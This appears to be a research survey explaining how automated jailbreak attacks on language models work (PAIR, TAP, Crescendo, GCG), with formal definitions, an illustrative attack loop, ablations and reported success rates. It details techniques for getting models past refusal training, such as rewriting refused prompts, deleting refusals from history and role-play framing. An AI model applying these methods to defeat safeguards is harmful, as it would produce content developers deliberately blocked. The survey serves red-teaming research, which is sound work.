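# Multi-turn jailbreak attacks on language models: how PAIR, TAP and Crescendo adapt each prompt to the model's replies

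## Jailbreaks, and the models that take part in an automated attack

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, but since 2023 researchers have published methods that automate the work, including PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) and Crescendo. In all three, one language model writes a prompt, another replies, and the first uses the reply to write the next prompt.

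### Safety training and refusal

A language model first learns from large amounts of text scraped from the internet, some of it objectionable. Developers then train it further so that it will not reproduce the worst of that material on request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual method. Annotators mark which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. When annotators prefer a polite refusal to a bomb recipe, the language model learns to decline. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out.

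This later training changes what the model tends to write but does not delete what it learned before. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced Crescendo, therefore describes jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it will do.

Refusal has become less all-or-nothing. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe-completion" training, which aims for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display and may be planning a party or building explosives. An answer from a model trained this way counts as a jailbreak only if it contains the forbidden part.

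Many products also run filters outside the model, on both prompts and replies. On two of the ten tasks that Russinovich and colleagues ran by hand on Google's Gemini service, a separate filter reacted after the model had written the forbidden text. They counted both tasks as successful attacks on the model, which is fair, though a user of the service would have seen something different.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in one line. Take a target model LLM, a harmful goal G, and a function JUDGE that returns "true" when a reply fulfils the goal. Then:

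find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

P can be a sequence of any length, made up of any tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It can be a whole ten-turn conversation, because a chat model receives the conversation as a single sequence.

### Access to the model, and the missing memory

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 2, look at every parameter, and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the probability of each possible output. This is called white-box access. Most commercial models offer only black-box access, which means users can send prompts and read replies but can't see the weights or probabilities. PAIR, TAP and Crescendo need only black-box access. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) conclude in the TAP paper, *Tree of Attacks*, that keeping a model's details secret does not prevent attacks on it.

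A chat model has no memory between turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), so the program around the model resends the earlier turns each time. OpenAI's programming guide *Conversation state* illustrates this with a knock-knock joke, in which the program has to send "knock knock", "Who's there?" and "Orange" in one request to get a sensible response to "Orange". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude. Both companies now offer ways to keep the conversation on their own servers, but OpenAI still bills for the earlier tokens at every turn.

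Whoever assembles the request therefore controls the conversation history. A program can drop a turn that ended in a refusal and send the rest with a different question in its place. The model then answers from a history that doesn't include the refusal.

### Attacker model, target and judge

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to write about pineapples, and a tester wants to know how reliably it follows the rule. The tester's objective is to get the chatbot, the target, to write a paragraph on how to choose a ripe pineapple. A second language model, the attacker model, receives the objective and instructions, then writes a first prompt, such as a plain request for the paragraph. The target refuses. A third model, the judge, compares the reply with the objective and scores it zero.

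The program sends the prompt, reply and score back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt requesting a shopper's guide to tropical fruit. If the guide covers mangoes and papayas, the score is zero again. If it includes three sentences on the smell and colour of a ripe pineapple, the judge returns a one and the program stops. The judge also has to score ambiguous replies, such as a guide that describes a spiky golden fruit without naming it, and judges make enough errors to change the published success rates.

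In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) find this loop of attack, reply, evaluation and adaptation in a family of systems. The systems differ in which models they use and what each model does. In the main experiments of the PAIR paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), the open-weight model Mixtral writes the prompts, and Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to classify unsafe text, acts as the judge. TAP's judge also screens the prompts before they reach the target. The automated version of Crescendo uses GPT-4 as both attacker and judge, but GPT-4 is safety-trained too, and Russinovich and colleagues report that the attacker model sometimes refused to write attacks.

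### Before PAIR: human labour or a gradient search

In mid-2023 a tester had two main ways to find a jailbreak. One was to write it, or to copy one from a website such as jailbreakchat.com, where people posted templates that told the model to play an unrestricted character. Writing jailbreaks takes imagination and a lot of time, and it exposes people to large amounts of toxic text. Purpura and colleagues note that crowdsourced attacks tend to follow templates and add little coverage, so paying more people has limited benefit. Popular templates are also easy to recognise. By the time Chao, Robey and colleagues tried ten of the most popular ones, the templates worked on average for 56% of objectives against Vicuna, a lightly protected open model, for 3% against GPT-4, and for none against Llama 2.

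The other way was GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. GCG leaves the forbidden request as it is and appends a suffix, twenty tokens long in their main comparison. The search then looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, "Sure, here is" followed by the request restated. The reasoning is that a model which has started to comply will usually carry on. In symbols, the search minimises

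L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the request with its suffix and y is the agreeable opening. Each step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of L at every position in the suffix, which gives an estimate of which replacement tokens would lower L the most. Keep the best 256 for each position.
2. Draw 512 candidate suffixes at random, each with one token replaced from those lists.
3. Run the model on all 512, and keep the candidate with the lowest L.

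GCG needs the model's weights to compute the gradient in the first step. Its 500 steps of 512 candidates come to 256,000 model evaluations for one objective. Later papers quote this figure when they compare their query counts with GCG's.

Comparing query counts somewhat overstates the later methods' advantage. A GCG "query" is a pass through the tester's own copy of the model that scores a fixed opening phrase, whereas a PAIR query makes the target write out a reply. Chao, Robey and colleagues report ten queries per success for PAIR against Vicuna; GCG needed about 25,000 times as many. The difference in time was smaller. GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, about 190 times as long as the 34 seconds PAIR took through paid online services.

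GCG worked well on the models whose weights it used. Zou and colleagues obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Some suffixes found on open models also transferred to closed ones. When they tried several suffixes for each request, at least one succeeded for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT rates were higher partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. A tester without the target's weights could therefore still use GCG, but with much less certainty about the result.

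The suffixes mostly look like gibberish, which makes them easy to catch with a perplexity filter, which rejects text too improbable to be ordinary writing. When Chao, Robey and colleagues tested such a filter, it cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%. They designed PAIR as a middle ground between the two older approaches. It automatically generates prompts that read as if a person wrote them.

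### The lists of objectives

Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for GCG against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 when it searched for a separate suffix for each behaviour. Chao, Robey and colleagues ran GCG on the same model with different objectives and a different judge, and got 2%. Standard test sets exist because of discrepancies like this one, and three such sets recur in the work on PAIR, TAP and Crescendo.

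AdvBench came out alongside GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions. An attack on a behaviour succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. Work on adaptive attacks mostly uses the behaviours, and often only a subset of 50.

HarmBench, from February 2024, is larger and more varied. Of its 510 behaviours, 200 are plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 refer to an image. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for the final test, so that nobody tunes an attack on the behaviours used to test it. They wrote the contextual behaviours so that a search engine would be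 of little help with them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls these contextual behaviours particularly important because a realistic setting substantially raises the success of jailbreaks.

JailbreakBench followed in spring 2024 with 100 behaviours in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. A little over half are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Each behaviour is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. A request to plan a fake charity, for instance, is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally misused donations. A model that also refuses the harmless requests is reacting to keywords, so its low jailbreak rate deserves less credit. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues also keep a public archive of the prompts and replies from each attack so others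 can check a claimed success.

All three sets list things to ask for. Finding the prompt, or the conversation, that obtains them is the attack's job.

### Three papers, and the case for publishing them

The PAIR paper appeared on 12 October 2023. TAP followed in December and builds directly on PAIR, but it generates several variants of each prompt instead of one and discards the weak ones. Crescendo, which appeared on 2 April 2024, spreads the attack over a conversation whose individual messages look innocent. The teams have since revised their papers, so some results are newer than these dates suggest. TAP's tables include GPT-4o, which did not exist in December 2023, and PAIR's main results use JailbreakBench, which came out half a year after PAIR.

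Mehrotra and colleagues observe that anyone can use an automated attack without understanding language models. They give this as a reason to take such attacks seriously, but it is equally a reason to hesitate before releasing one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues defended publishing their attack by arguing that the techniques were simple, that any determined team would have found them, and that hand-written jailbreaks were already all over the internet, so the added harm was small "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. Developers also need attacks to test their models against before release, and people cannot test enough cases by hand. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues add that published jailbreaks can serve as training data for more resistant models.

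Before releasing the tool that automates Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, supplied worked examples and the tool, and waited three months. No company complained or asked for more time, and one worked with the team to improve its filters. Microsoft publicly described its own new defences, which SC Media reported included a filter that analyses the pattern of a whole conversation. The team then released the tool as part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source kit for testing AI systems. They said they did this because existing protections concentrated on single prompts and overlooked a simpler method that ordinary users could exploit.

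Three months was evidently enough time to adjust a filter, but probably not to do much else. In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem still knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except filters on the model's output (*Crescendo*, 2025).

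## What it means for an attack to depend on the model's replies

Suppose two testers each ask five questions of the chatbot that must not write about pineapples. The first writes all five in advance and sends them in order, regardless of the replies. The second reads each reply before writing the next question. The transcripts may look alike, but the first attack is response-independent, or open-loop, and the second is response-dependent, or closed-loop. The loop terms come from control engineering, where a heating timer is open-loop and a thermostat is closed-loop.

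### The two definitions

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, define both kinds of attack in a few lines of notation. SEMA itself is a method for training an attacker model to write whole conversations in advance, but the definitions apply to other attacks too. A closed loop looks like this:

q_t^adv ∼ π_A( · | q, q_<t^adv, r_<t, s_<t )

r_t ∼ π_V( · | q_≤t^adv, r_<t )

s = J(q, r_T)

The symbols mean the following:

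- q is the objective, for instance a paragraph on how to choose a ripe pineapple.
- q_t^adv is the prompt that the attacker sends at turn t ("adv" is short for adversarial), r_t is the target's reply, and s_t is the judge's score for that reply.
- T is the number of turns. The subscript <t means "at all turns before t", and ≤t includes turn t as well.
- A is the attacker, V is the target (Feng and colleagues call it the victim), and J is the judge.
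- π_A and π_V are policies, which assign a probability to every text that the attacker or the target might write next. Probabilities come in because language models usually sample their words, so the same input can give different text on different runs.
- The sign ∼ means "is drawn from". The dot stands for the text about to be drawn, and everything to the right of the bar is information that its probability can depend on.

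The attacker samples prompt t given the objective and all earlier prompts, replies and scores. The target samples its reply given the conversation so far. Earlier scores can guide the attacker, but the attack's success depends only on the judge's score for the last reply, which is either 1 or 0.

An open loop changes only the attacker's line:

(q_1^adv, …, q_T^adv) ∼ π_A( · | p_sys, q )

Here p_sys is the attacker model's standing instruction. It is the same for every objective, so in effect the attacker draws the whole sequence of prompts from the objective alone. The lines for the target and the judge are unchanged. The target still answers every prompt, and each answer is added to the history it receives at the next turn. An open-loop attack can therefore be a real conversation, in which the target's early replies affect its later replies but not the prompts.

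The prompts in an open loop can still build on one another. A language model writes from left to right, so its third prompt follows from its first two, and the probability of prompt t is

π_A( q_t^adv | p_sys, q, q_<t^adv )

An open-loop attack lacks only the earlier replies, r_<t, and their scores, s_<t, that a closed-loop attack uses. Anyone who can run the attacker can test for this by keeping the objective and earlier prompts fixed, swapping the target's replies and their scores for different ones, and sampling the next prompt many times for each swap. If no swap changes how often each prompt comes up, the attack is open-loop.

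At the first turn there are no earlier replies, so the two definitions are the same. An attack that sends a single prompt once can't be closed-loop.

### Does the target keep the history?

In the closed-loop definition above, the target receives the whole conversation. That is wrong for PAIR. Chao, Robey and colleagues run the attacker model as one continuing chat, so each new prompt can draw on all the failed ones, but the target "responds without context or history". In the pseudocode that Mehrotra and colleagues give for TAP, the target likewise receives one prompt and nothing else. For both attacks the target's line should be

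r_t ∼ π_V( · | q_t^adv )

Whether the attacker reads the replies and whether the target keeps the history are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations exist. The table below includes a few attacks besides PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. FlipAttack reverses the text of the request and sends it in one prompt. Jigsaw Puzzle cuts the request into harmless-looking pieces, sends them over several turns, and asks the target to put them together. The Contextual Interaction Attack generates all its questions in a single call to a language model. X-Teaming plans a conversation, then revises its prompts when the judge's score drops.

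| | The target sees each prompt afresh | The target keeps the history |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker reads the replies** | PAIR, TAP | Crescendo, X-Teaming |
| **The attacker does not read the replies** | FlipAttack, a template copied from a website | Jigsaw Puzzle, Contextual Interaction Attack, SEMA |

GCG, which uses gradients to search for a prompt suffix, does not fit the table well. It never uses the model's replies, but it adjusts the suffix based on the model's probabilities, and Feng and colleagues do not class it as open-loop.

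In PAIR and TAP, only the attacker model has a multi-turn conversation. When PAIR's attacker model has written its fourth prompt, it is in a long exchange, but the target has received four separate one-message chats. If the fourth prompt works, PAIR returns that one prompt, which anyone can try in a new chat, whereas Crescendo produces a whole conversation.

Most recent authors classify an attack as single-turn or multi-turn by what the target model receives. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a single-turn attack as one that succeeds in a single query without using conversation history. That definition fits the prompt PAIR returns, even if many earlier prompts failed. Feng and colleagues write that PAIR and TAP refine prompts over several "attempts", and reserve "next-turn" for attacks like Crescendo. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, includes both "sequential context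 construction and adaptive querying" in its definition. PAIR queries adaptively but builds no context in the target. The survey also budgets turns and queries separately, allowing several queries per turn, so PAIR is most naturally a one-turn attack with many queries under that scheme.

This usage is preferable because it helps in choosing defenses. Russinovich and colleagues observe that a system with no conversation history may be harder to attack with Crescendo. Removing the history would do nothing against PAIR, which already sends each prompt to the target without any history.

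Crescendo is multi-turn for both the attacker and the target, but the program keeps a separate history for each. When the target refuses a prompt, the program deletes it from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused, so the attacker model can learn from it. Until the target accepts a prompt, Crescendo works much as PAIR does at that point in the conversation. The difference is that Crescendo keeps accepted turns in the target's history, while PAIR's target receives each prompt without any earlier turns.

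Even when the target keeps the conversation history, the attack may not need it. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) leaves an attack's prompts as written and measures how many of the earlier ones it can remove. An attacker might need four replies to write its fifth prompt, but that prompt might work on a target that has seen none of the earlier turns. If so, the attacker could send the fifth prompt alone.

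### Wording, reference and stopping

Some attacks are hard to classify even with exact definitions. For example, a tester might write two prompts in advance, the first asking for a list of tropical fruits and the second saying "expand on the second item you listed". This attack is open-loop by definition, because the target's replies can't change the wording of either prompt. But the subject of the second prompt still depends on the first reply. If the target lists papaya, mango and pineapple, the tester is asking about mangoes.

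A reply can change the words the attacker sends next (dependence of wording), or it can contain what the attacker's fixed words refer to (dependence of reference). The closed-loop definition covers only dependence of wording. Dependence of reference requires a target that keeps the conversation history. A PAIR prompt can't refer to "the second item you listed", because its target has no earlier replies in its history.

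Crescendo uses both. Russinovich and colleagues outline a typical attack in which a person could have written every prompt beforehand: the model lists some concerns, the attacker asks about "the second concern", and the next prompt asks the model to combine "those quotes" into an article.

Russinovich and colleagues also compared a prompt that names something with one that refers back to it, using a three-turn conversation with Llama 2 70B about a swear word. They measured success as the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure". This was 99.9% when the last prompt called the word "it" and below 1% when the prompt named the word. Although the result comes from one short conversation with one model, it is good evidence that referring back matters. It is weaker evidence that the prompt has to refer to the target's reply, because the previous prompt had also named the word, so "it"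 could just as easily refer to the tester's own question.

A more careful tester might write two versions of each follow-up, one for an answer and one for a refusal. This attack is closed-loop even though every prompt is written in advance, because the version sent depends on the target's reply, and swapping the replies would change the next prompt. Covering every combination of answers and refusals over T turns takes 2^T − 1 prompts, which is 31 for five turns and 1,023 for ten. This is feasible only because the tester sorts each reply into one of two categories. Nobody could prepare a follow-up for every possible paragraph about fruit, so an attacker that uses the paragraph's content has to see the reply before writing the next prompt.

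Many published attacks plan prompts in advance and also react to the model's replies. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) break multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts, including one that generates the prompts, one that repairs a failed prompt, and one that decides whether to go on, retry, restart or stop. They label prompt generation "online" in two of the five attacks they compare, Crescendo and X-Teaming, and "offline" in the other three, Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker. Feng and colleagues do not count Chain of Attack or Foot-In-The-Door as open-loop, but the two classifications are compatible because they cover different things. Zhang and colleagues label the first draft of the conversation, which these attacks write in advance, while Feng and colleagues classify the whole attack, including the revisions it makes after seeing replies. A planned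 conversation with reactive repairs is closed-loop by the definition in symbols.

In dependence of stopping, the replies affect only how long the attack goes on. For example, a program could draw complete five-turn scripts from the open-loop formula, run each in a new chat, and stop as soon as the judge marks a reply as a success. The replies determine how many scripts the program sends, but not what the scripts contain. This can greatly raise the success rate without improving the prompts. If each script has a one-in-five chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone can wrap any attack in a loop like this, and they treat the loop as separate from the attack inside it.

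An attack that stops at the first reply the judge marks as a success also counts some of the judge's mistakes as successes. X-Teaming stops this way. When Feng and colleagues reran the same judge on the same X-Teaming output, with its sampling temperature still at zero, 15.1% of the original successes became failures. Some of what looks like adaptation to the target is therefore chance variation in the judge's verdicts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, sensibly do not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the identity of the judge is unclear.

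PAIR and TAP depend on the replies for their wording and their stopping point. Crescendo depends on them for reference as well.

An invented dialogue has none of these kinds of dependence, although it looks the most like a conversation. The tester writes one long prompt in which an imaginary assistant readily answers a series of questions about pineapples, then adds a real question at the end. Many-shot jailbreaking works roughly like this, with more than a hundred made-up examples. The prompt can even include "expand on the second item you listed", because the tester wrote the list. If the program sends the prompt once, this is an open-loop attack with one turn.

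The case is less clear when the dialogue took place. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* describes M2S, a method that rewrites a multi-turn conversation as a single prompt. If an attacker found that conversation by reading a model's replies, those replies shaped the prompt's wording. But whoever uses the finished prompt sends it once, and the new target's reply can't change it, so the attack is open-loop in use even though the attacker found it through a closed-loop process.

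### Which model's replies, and when

Most reusable jailbreaks adapt to a model's replies only while they are being developed. Whoever wrote a popular template probably adjusted it several times after reading a chatbot's refusals, but the person who copies it from a website uses it as a fixed text. SEMA's attacker model also learned from a target's replies during training, although it reads none when it attacks. A description of an attack as closed-loop therefore needs to specify which model's replies it uses and during which run.

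To compare SEMA with older attacks, Feng and colleagues first ran Crescendo and several similar attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, and X-Teaming against GPT-4o. They then extracted the prompts from those conversations and sent them to each model under test. The results labeled "Crescendo" therefore come from fixed prompts, which could not change in response to the tested model's replies. Even GPT-4.1-mini received these prompts in a new conversation, where its replies could differ from the ones the attacker model had read.

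The recorded Crescendo prompts succeeded on 48.5% of AdvBench objectives against GPT-4.1-mini, 36.0% against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 35.2% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These figures don't show how much of the gap of about twelve points arose because the attacker never saw the replies of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, since some models are easier to jailbreak than others. X-Teaming developed its prompts against GPT-4o, for example, yet they succeeded more often on GPT-4.1-mini (44.2%) than on GPT-4o (35.8%).

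Russinovich and colleagues took questions from successful Crescendo attacks on other models and sent them, unchanged, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Most tasks still worked to some extent, but attacks tailored to the target did better, and the borrowed questions had a success rate close to zero on two difficult tasks. Some questions referred to text that only the original model had written, so the researchers call the results a lower bound on how well such attacks transfer. Replayed questions are not adapted to the target's replies, and some may also refer to text the target never wrote. Repairing those references by hand before replaying the questions could separate the two effects.

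A person who improvises by answering each reply is running a closed loop even without automation, because Feng and colleagues allow the attacker to be a language model "or any other mechanism". Russinovich and colleagues first carried out Crescendo this way, with at most four attempts per task. After a refusal, they usually edited and resubmitted the message, or started a new chat if the interface didn't allow editing.

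The swap test is much harder to run on people than on programs, because the same attacker must face the same conversation twice with different replies, and a person will remember the first time. People also carry lessons from one objective to the next, whereas PAIR starts each objective with an empty history. A skilled tester's tenth conversation may depend on replies from the previous nine, which won't appear in its transcript.

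## Refinement: how PAIR rewrites a failed prompt

PAIR automates the routine of a patient tester who, after a refusal, works out what went wrong, rewords the request and tries again in a new chat. Chao and colleagues modelled it on social engineering, the practice of talking people into things they should refuse. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones, so PAIR uses the target's replies only to refine the next prompt.

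### The loop

The program gives the attacker model its instructions, the objective and an empty conversation history, C. It then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt, P ∼ q_A(C), where q_A is the probability distribution over the texts it might write given its history.
2. The program sends P to the target in a new chat and collects the reply, R ∼ q_T(P).
3. The judge reads both and returns a score, S = JUDGE(P, R), which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else.
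4. If S = 1, the program returns P and stops. If S = 0, it adds the prompt, reply and score to the history, C ← C + [P, R, S], and goes back to step 1.

If nothing has worked after K passes, the program gives up.

Llama Guard, the judge in Chao and colleagues' main experiments, only sorts replies into safe (0) and unsafe (1). Because the loop stops at the first 1, every score in the attacker model's history is a 0. These scores add no information beyond the request for another prompt, so any useful feedback has to come from the text of the replies. Chao and colleagues' instructions to the attacker model instead describe a score from 1 to 10, which would be more informative because a rise from 2 to 4 suggests that the last change helped.

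### Instructions and self-assessment

The attacker model's instructions explain the task and the answer format, give a phrase that the target's reply should ideally start with, and include a few example prompts with explanations of why they might work. The instructions come in three versions, which use role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority as their framings. Chao and colleagues took these framings from earlier research on persuading language models, and they normally use all three, in separate runs of the loop.

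The attacker model must answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. In the first field, "improvement", it writes a few sentences on what the target's last reply suggests and how the prompt should change. It then writes the new prompt in the second field, where it can draw on that assessment. This is a form of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer.

On the first pass, there is no reply to assess. With an open-weight attacker model, the program writes the start of the answer, leaves the assessment blank, and lets the model continue from the prompt field. Chao and colleagues could not do this with GPT-3.5, which tended to generate an assessment of a prompt that didn't exist. In long runs, the program also drops the oldest turns so that the history fits into the attacker model's input.

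### Streams and depth

Chao and colleagues call one run of the loop a stream. They run N streams in parallel, each for at most K passes, so PAIR sends the target at most N × K queries per objective. Their standard setting is 30 streams of up to 3 passes each, or at most 90 queries.

All the streams with the same framing start from identical instructions. They diverge because the attacker model samples its words with considerable randomness, at temperature 1. The target runs at temperature 0, so it nearly always picks its most likely next word, and sending it the same prompt twice would gain little.

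Suppose the objective is again the forbidden paragraph on ripe pineapples, and one stream has the role-play instructions. On the first pass, the assessment is blank, and the attacker model asks the target to play a greengrocer training a new assistant at the pineapple stand. The target refuses, and the judge returns 0. On the second pass, the attacker model writes that the target seems to have refused because of the fruit rather than the role. It keeps the greengrocer character and asks for a lesson on tropical fruit in general. The target gives the lesson but discusses only mangoes and papayas, so the judge returns 0 again.

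The third assessment is that the character works but the lesson has moved away from the objective. In the new prompt, the assistant asks about the spiky fruit at the end of the shelf. The target explains that a ripe one smells sweet at the base and has turned from green to gold. The judge returns 1, and the program reports the third prompt as the jailbreak. If that prompt had failed too, the stream would have ended there, even if the prompt looked promising.

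With a fixed budget, running more streams to try more starting ideas leaves fewer passes to repair each one. In tests of streams of up to twelve passes, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, and each further pass added less. Beyond 50 passes, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore chose many shallow streams.

### Results on the models of 2023 and early 2024

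Chao and colleagues ran this setting on the 100 objectives of JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker model.

| Target | Objectives achieved | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The last column averages over successes only. Against GPT-4, the 52 failed objectives used up to 90 queries each, and including those queries raises the average per success from 23.7 to about 121. The averages for Llama 2 and Claude Instant are based on four and three successes, respectively.

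Chao and colleagues attribute the low success rates on Llama 2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training. The choice of objectives also affects the rates. On 50 behaviours from AdvBench, with the weaker Vicuna as attacker model, PAIR had a success rate of 62% against GPT-4, 10% against Llama 2 and 6% against each Claude model.

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, ran PAIR against 2024 models on 50 HarmBench objectives and checked the successes by hand. PAIR's success rate was 92% on Llama 3.1 405B, 62% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% on OpenAI's o1-preview. They also got 34% on Llama 2 7B, where Chao and colleagues had got 4%. Because results for the same model differ this much between papers, comparing rates from different papers can't reliably show a trend.

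*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the most recent large measurement, reports much lower success rates. Franco ran 8 streams of up to 12 passes, with an attacker model that no longer refuses anything. PAIR succeeded in 7.66% of 4,346 attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 4.70% of 3,766 attempts on Fable 5, in a run that a software fault cut short. Franco dropped PAIR from the tests of the newer Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

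Part of the drop comes from stricter counting. Franco accepts a jailbreak only if four of five judge models agree, and on Opus 4.8 the judges confirmed 15.5% of the replies that PAIR's own scorer had flagged as successes. PAIR stops searching when its scorer flags a success, so by the judges' standard about five in six of those stops were false positives. Some of them must have ended searches that still had passes left, so a better scorer might have let PAIR find more jailbreaks.

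### Which parts of the recipe matter

Chao and colleagues changed parts of PAIR one at a time, always with Vicuna as the target. Replacing Mixtral with Vicuna as the attacker model lowered the success rate from 88% to 78% and doubled the queries per success to 20. GPT-3.5 was the worst attacker, with a 69% success rate and 28.6 queries per success, although it is the largest of the three. The researchers suspect that its safety training held it back, and that its formatting was less reliable because the program could not write the start of its answers.

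The choice of attacker model matters more when the target is harder to jailbreak. Against Llama 3 8B, Sabbaghi and colleagues got a 20% success rate with Vicuna as the attacker and 66% with Mixtral. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 models and used them as attackers in more than 600 pairings, with PAIR as one of four attacks. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was strongest for the social-science questions, and the researchers suggest that persuasion draws on similar abilities. This is hard to confirm because the better models scored higher on nearly everything.

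Removing the example prompts from the instructions reduced the success rate from 93% to 76% and made the prompts more direct and less inventive. Removing the self-assessment reduced the rate to 87%. With the same attacker and target, the default setting scored 93% in this test but 88% in the main results. The six-point drop is barely larger than that difference, so it is weak evidence that the self-assessment helps. The 17-point drop is much stronger evidence that the examples help.

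The role-play framing, used on its own, produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna, and appeal to authority generally produced the fewest. A test on Vicuna can't show whether the two framings other than role-play would help against a better-protected model.

The attacker model, the examples and the framing all shape a stream's first prompt, before the target replies. The self-assessment can only help with rewriting, because it is blank on the first pass. It also made the smallest difference of the parts tested.

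### How much the feedback contributes

The first prompt in a stream cannot depend on any reply, so when PAIR opens 30 streams, any success among the 30 first prompts comes from sampling without feedback. The second prompt in a stream follows one reply and could draw on it. The finding that most successes came on "the first or second query" therefore combines prompts written without feedback and prompts written after it.

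Sampling alone can succeed often. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 30 first prompts works about 79% of the time. Most successes can therefore come early even if rewriting helps. Suppose feedback doubles a prompt's chance to 10% on the second pass. The first pass has already succeeded on 79% of the objectives, so the second can add at most 21 percentage points and will seem to contribute less, even though its prompts are twice as likely to work. The remaining objectives are also the hard ones, so we would expect diminishing returns from later passes whether or not the feedback helps.

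A fairer test of whether rewriting a prompt works better than writing a new one holds the budget fixed and compares 30 streams of depth 3 with 90 fresh first prompts. If a fresh prompt works 1% of the time on a hard objective, 90 of them have a 60% chance of at least one success. The streams have a 78% chance if rewriting raises the success rate to 2% for the later 60 prompts, and a 45% chance if rewriting lowers it to 0.5%.

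PAIR's rewritten prompts are probably often worse than the ones they replace. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran it for 15 passes against Llama 2 7B, and only two of its jailbreaks, 11% of the total, came after the third pass. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to move away from the objective, since the easiest way to avoid a refusal is to ask for something harmless. The general lesson on tropical fruit in the pineapple example was one such move. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts PAIR's attacker model writes are off-topic, and that leaving them in its history makes later ones more likely to be off-topic too.

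In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) compared PAIR at 20 iterations with a single persuasive rewrite of each request, using JailbreakBench objectives. On three small open models, PAIR's success rates were 17%, 31% and 60%, while the single rewrite's were 16%, 25% and 61%. The 19 extra rounds of feedback made almost no difference on two of the three models. Menon and Cheng observe that many of PAIR's rewritten prompts stayed so close to the original request that they triggered the same refusal.

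However, this comparison probably understates PAIR's effectiveness. Chao and colleagues achieved 88% with the same list of objectives on a larger version of Vicuna, while Menon and Cheng achieved 17%. Menon and Cheng also used a different attacker model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, and a different judge. Their result still shows that a long PAIR run is sometimes no more effective than one well-chosen rewrite.

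Franco's results suggest the opposite. The same kind of one-shot persuasion succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, compared with 7.66% and 4.70% for PAIR, even though PAIR's successes on Opus 4.8 also came mostly in the first two passes. But PAIR could make up to 96 queries per attempt, while the persuasion attack had only one. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the researchers used PAIR to make their attack prompts usable after the original versions failed. Both comparisons change the number of tries as well as the feedback.

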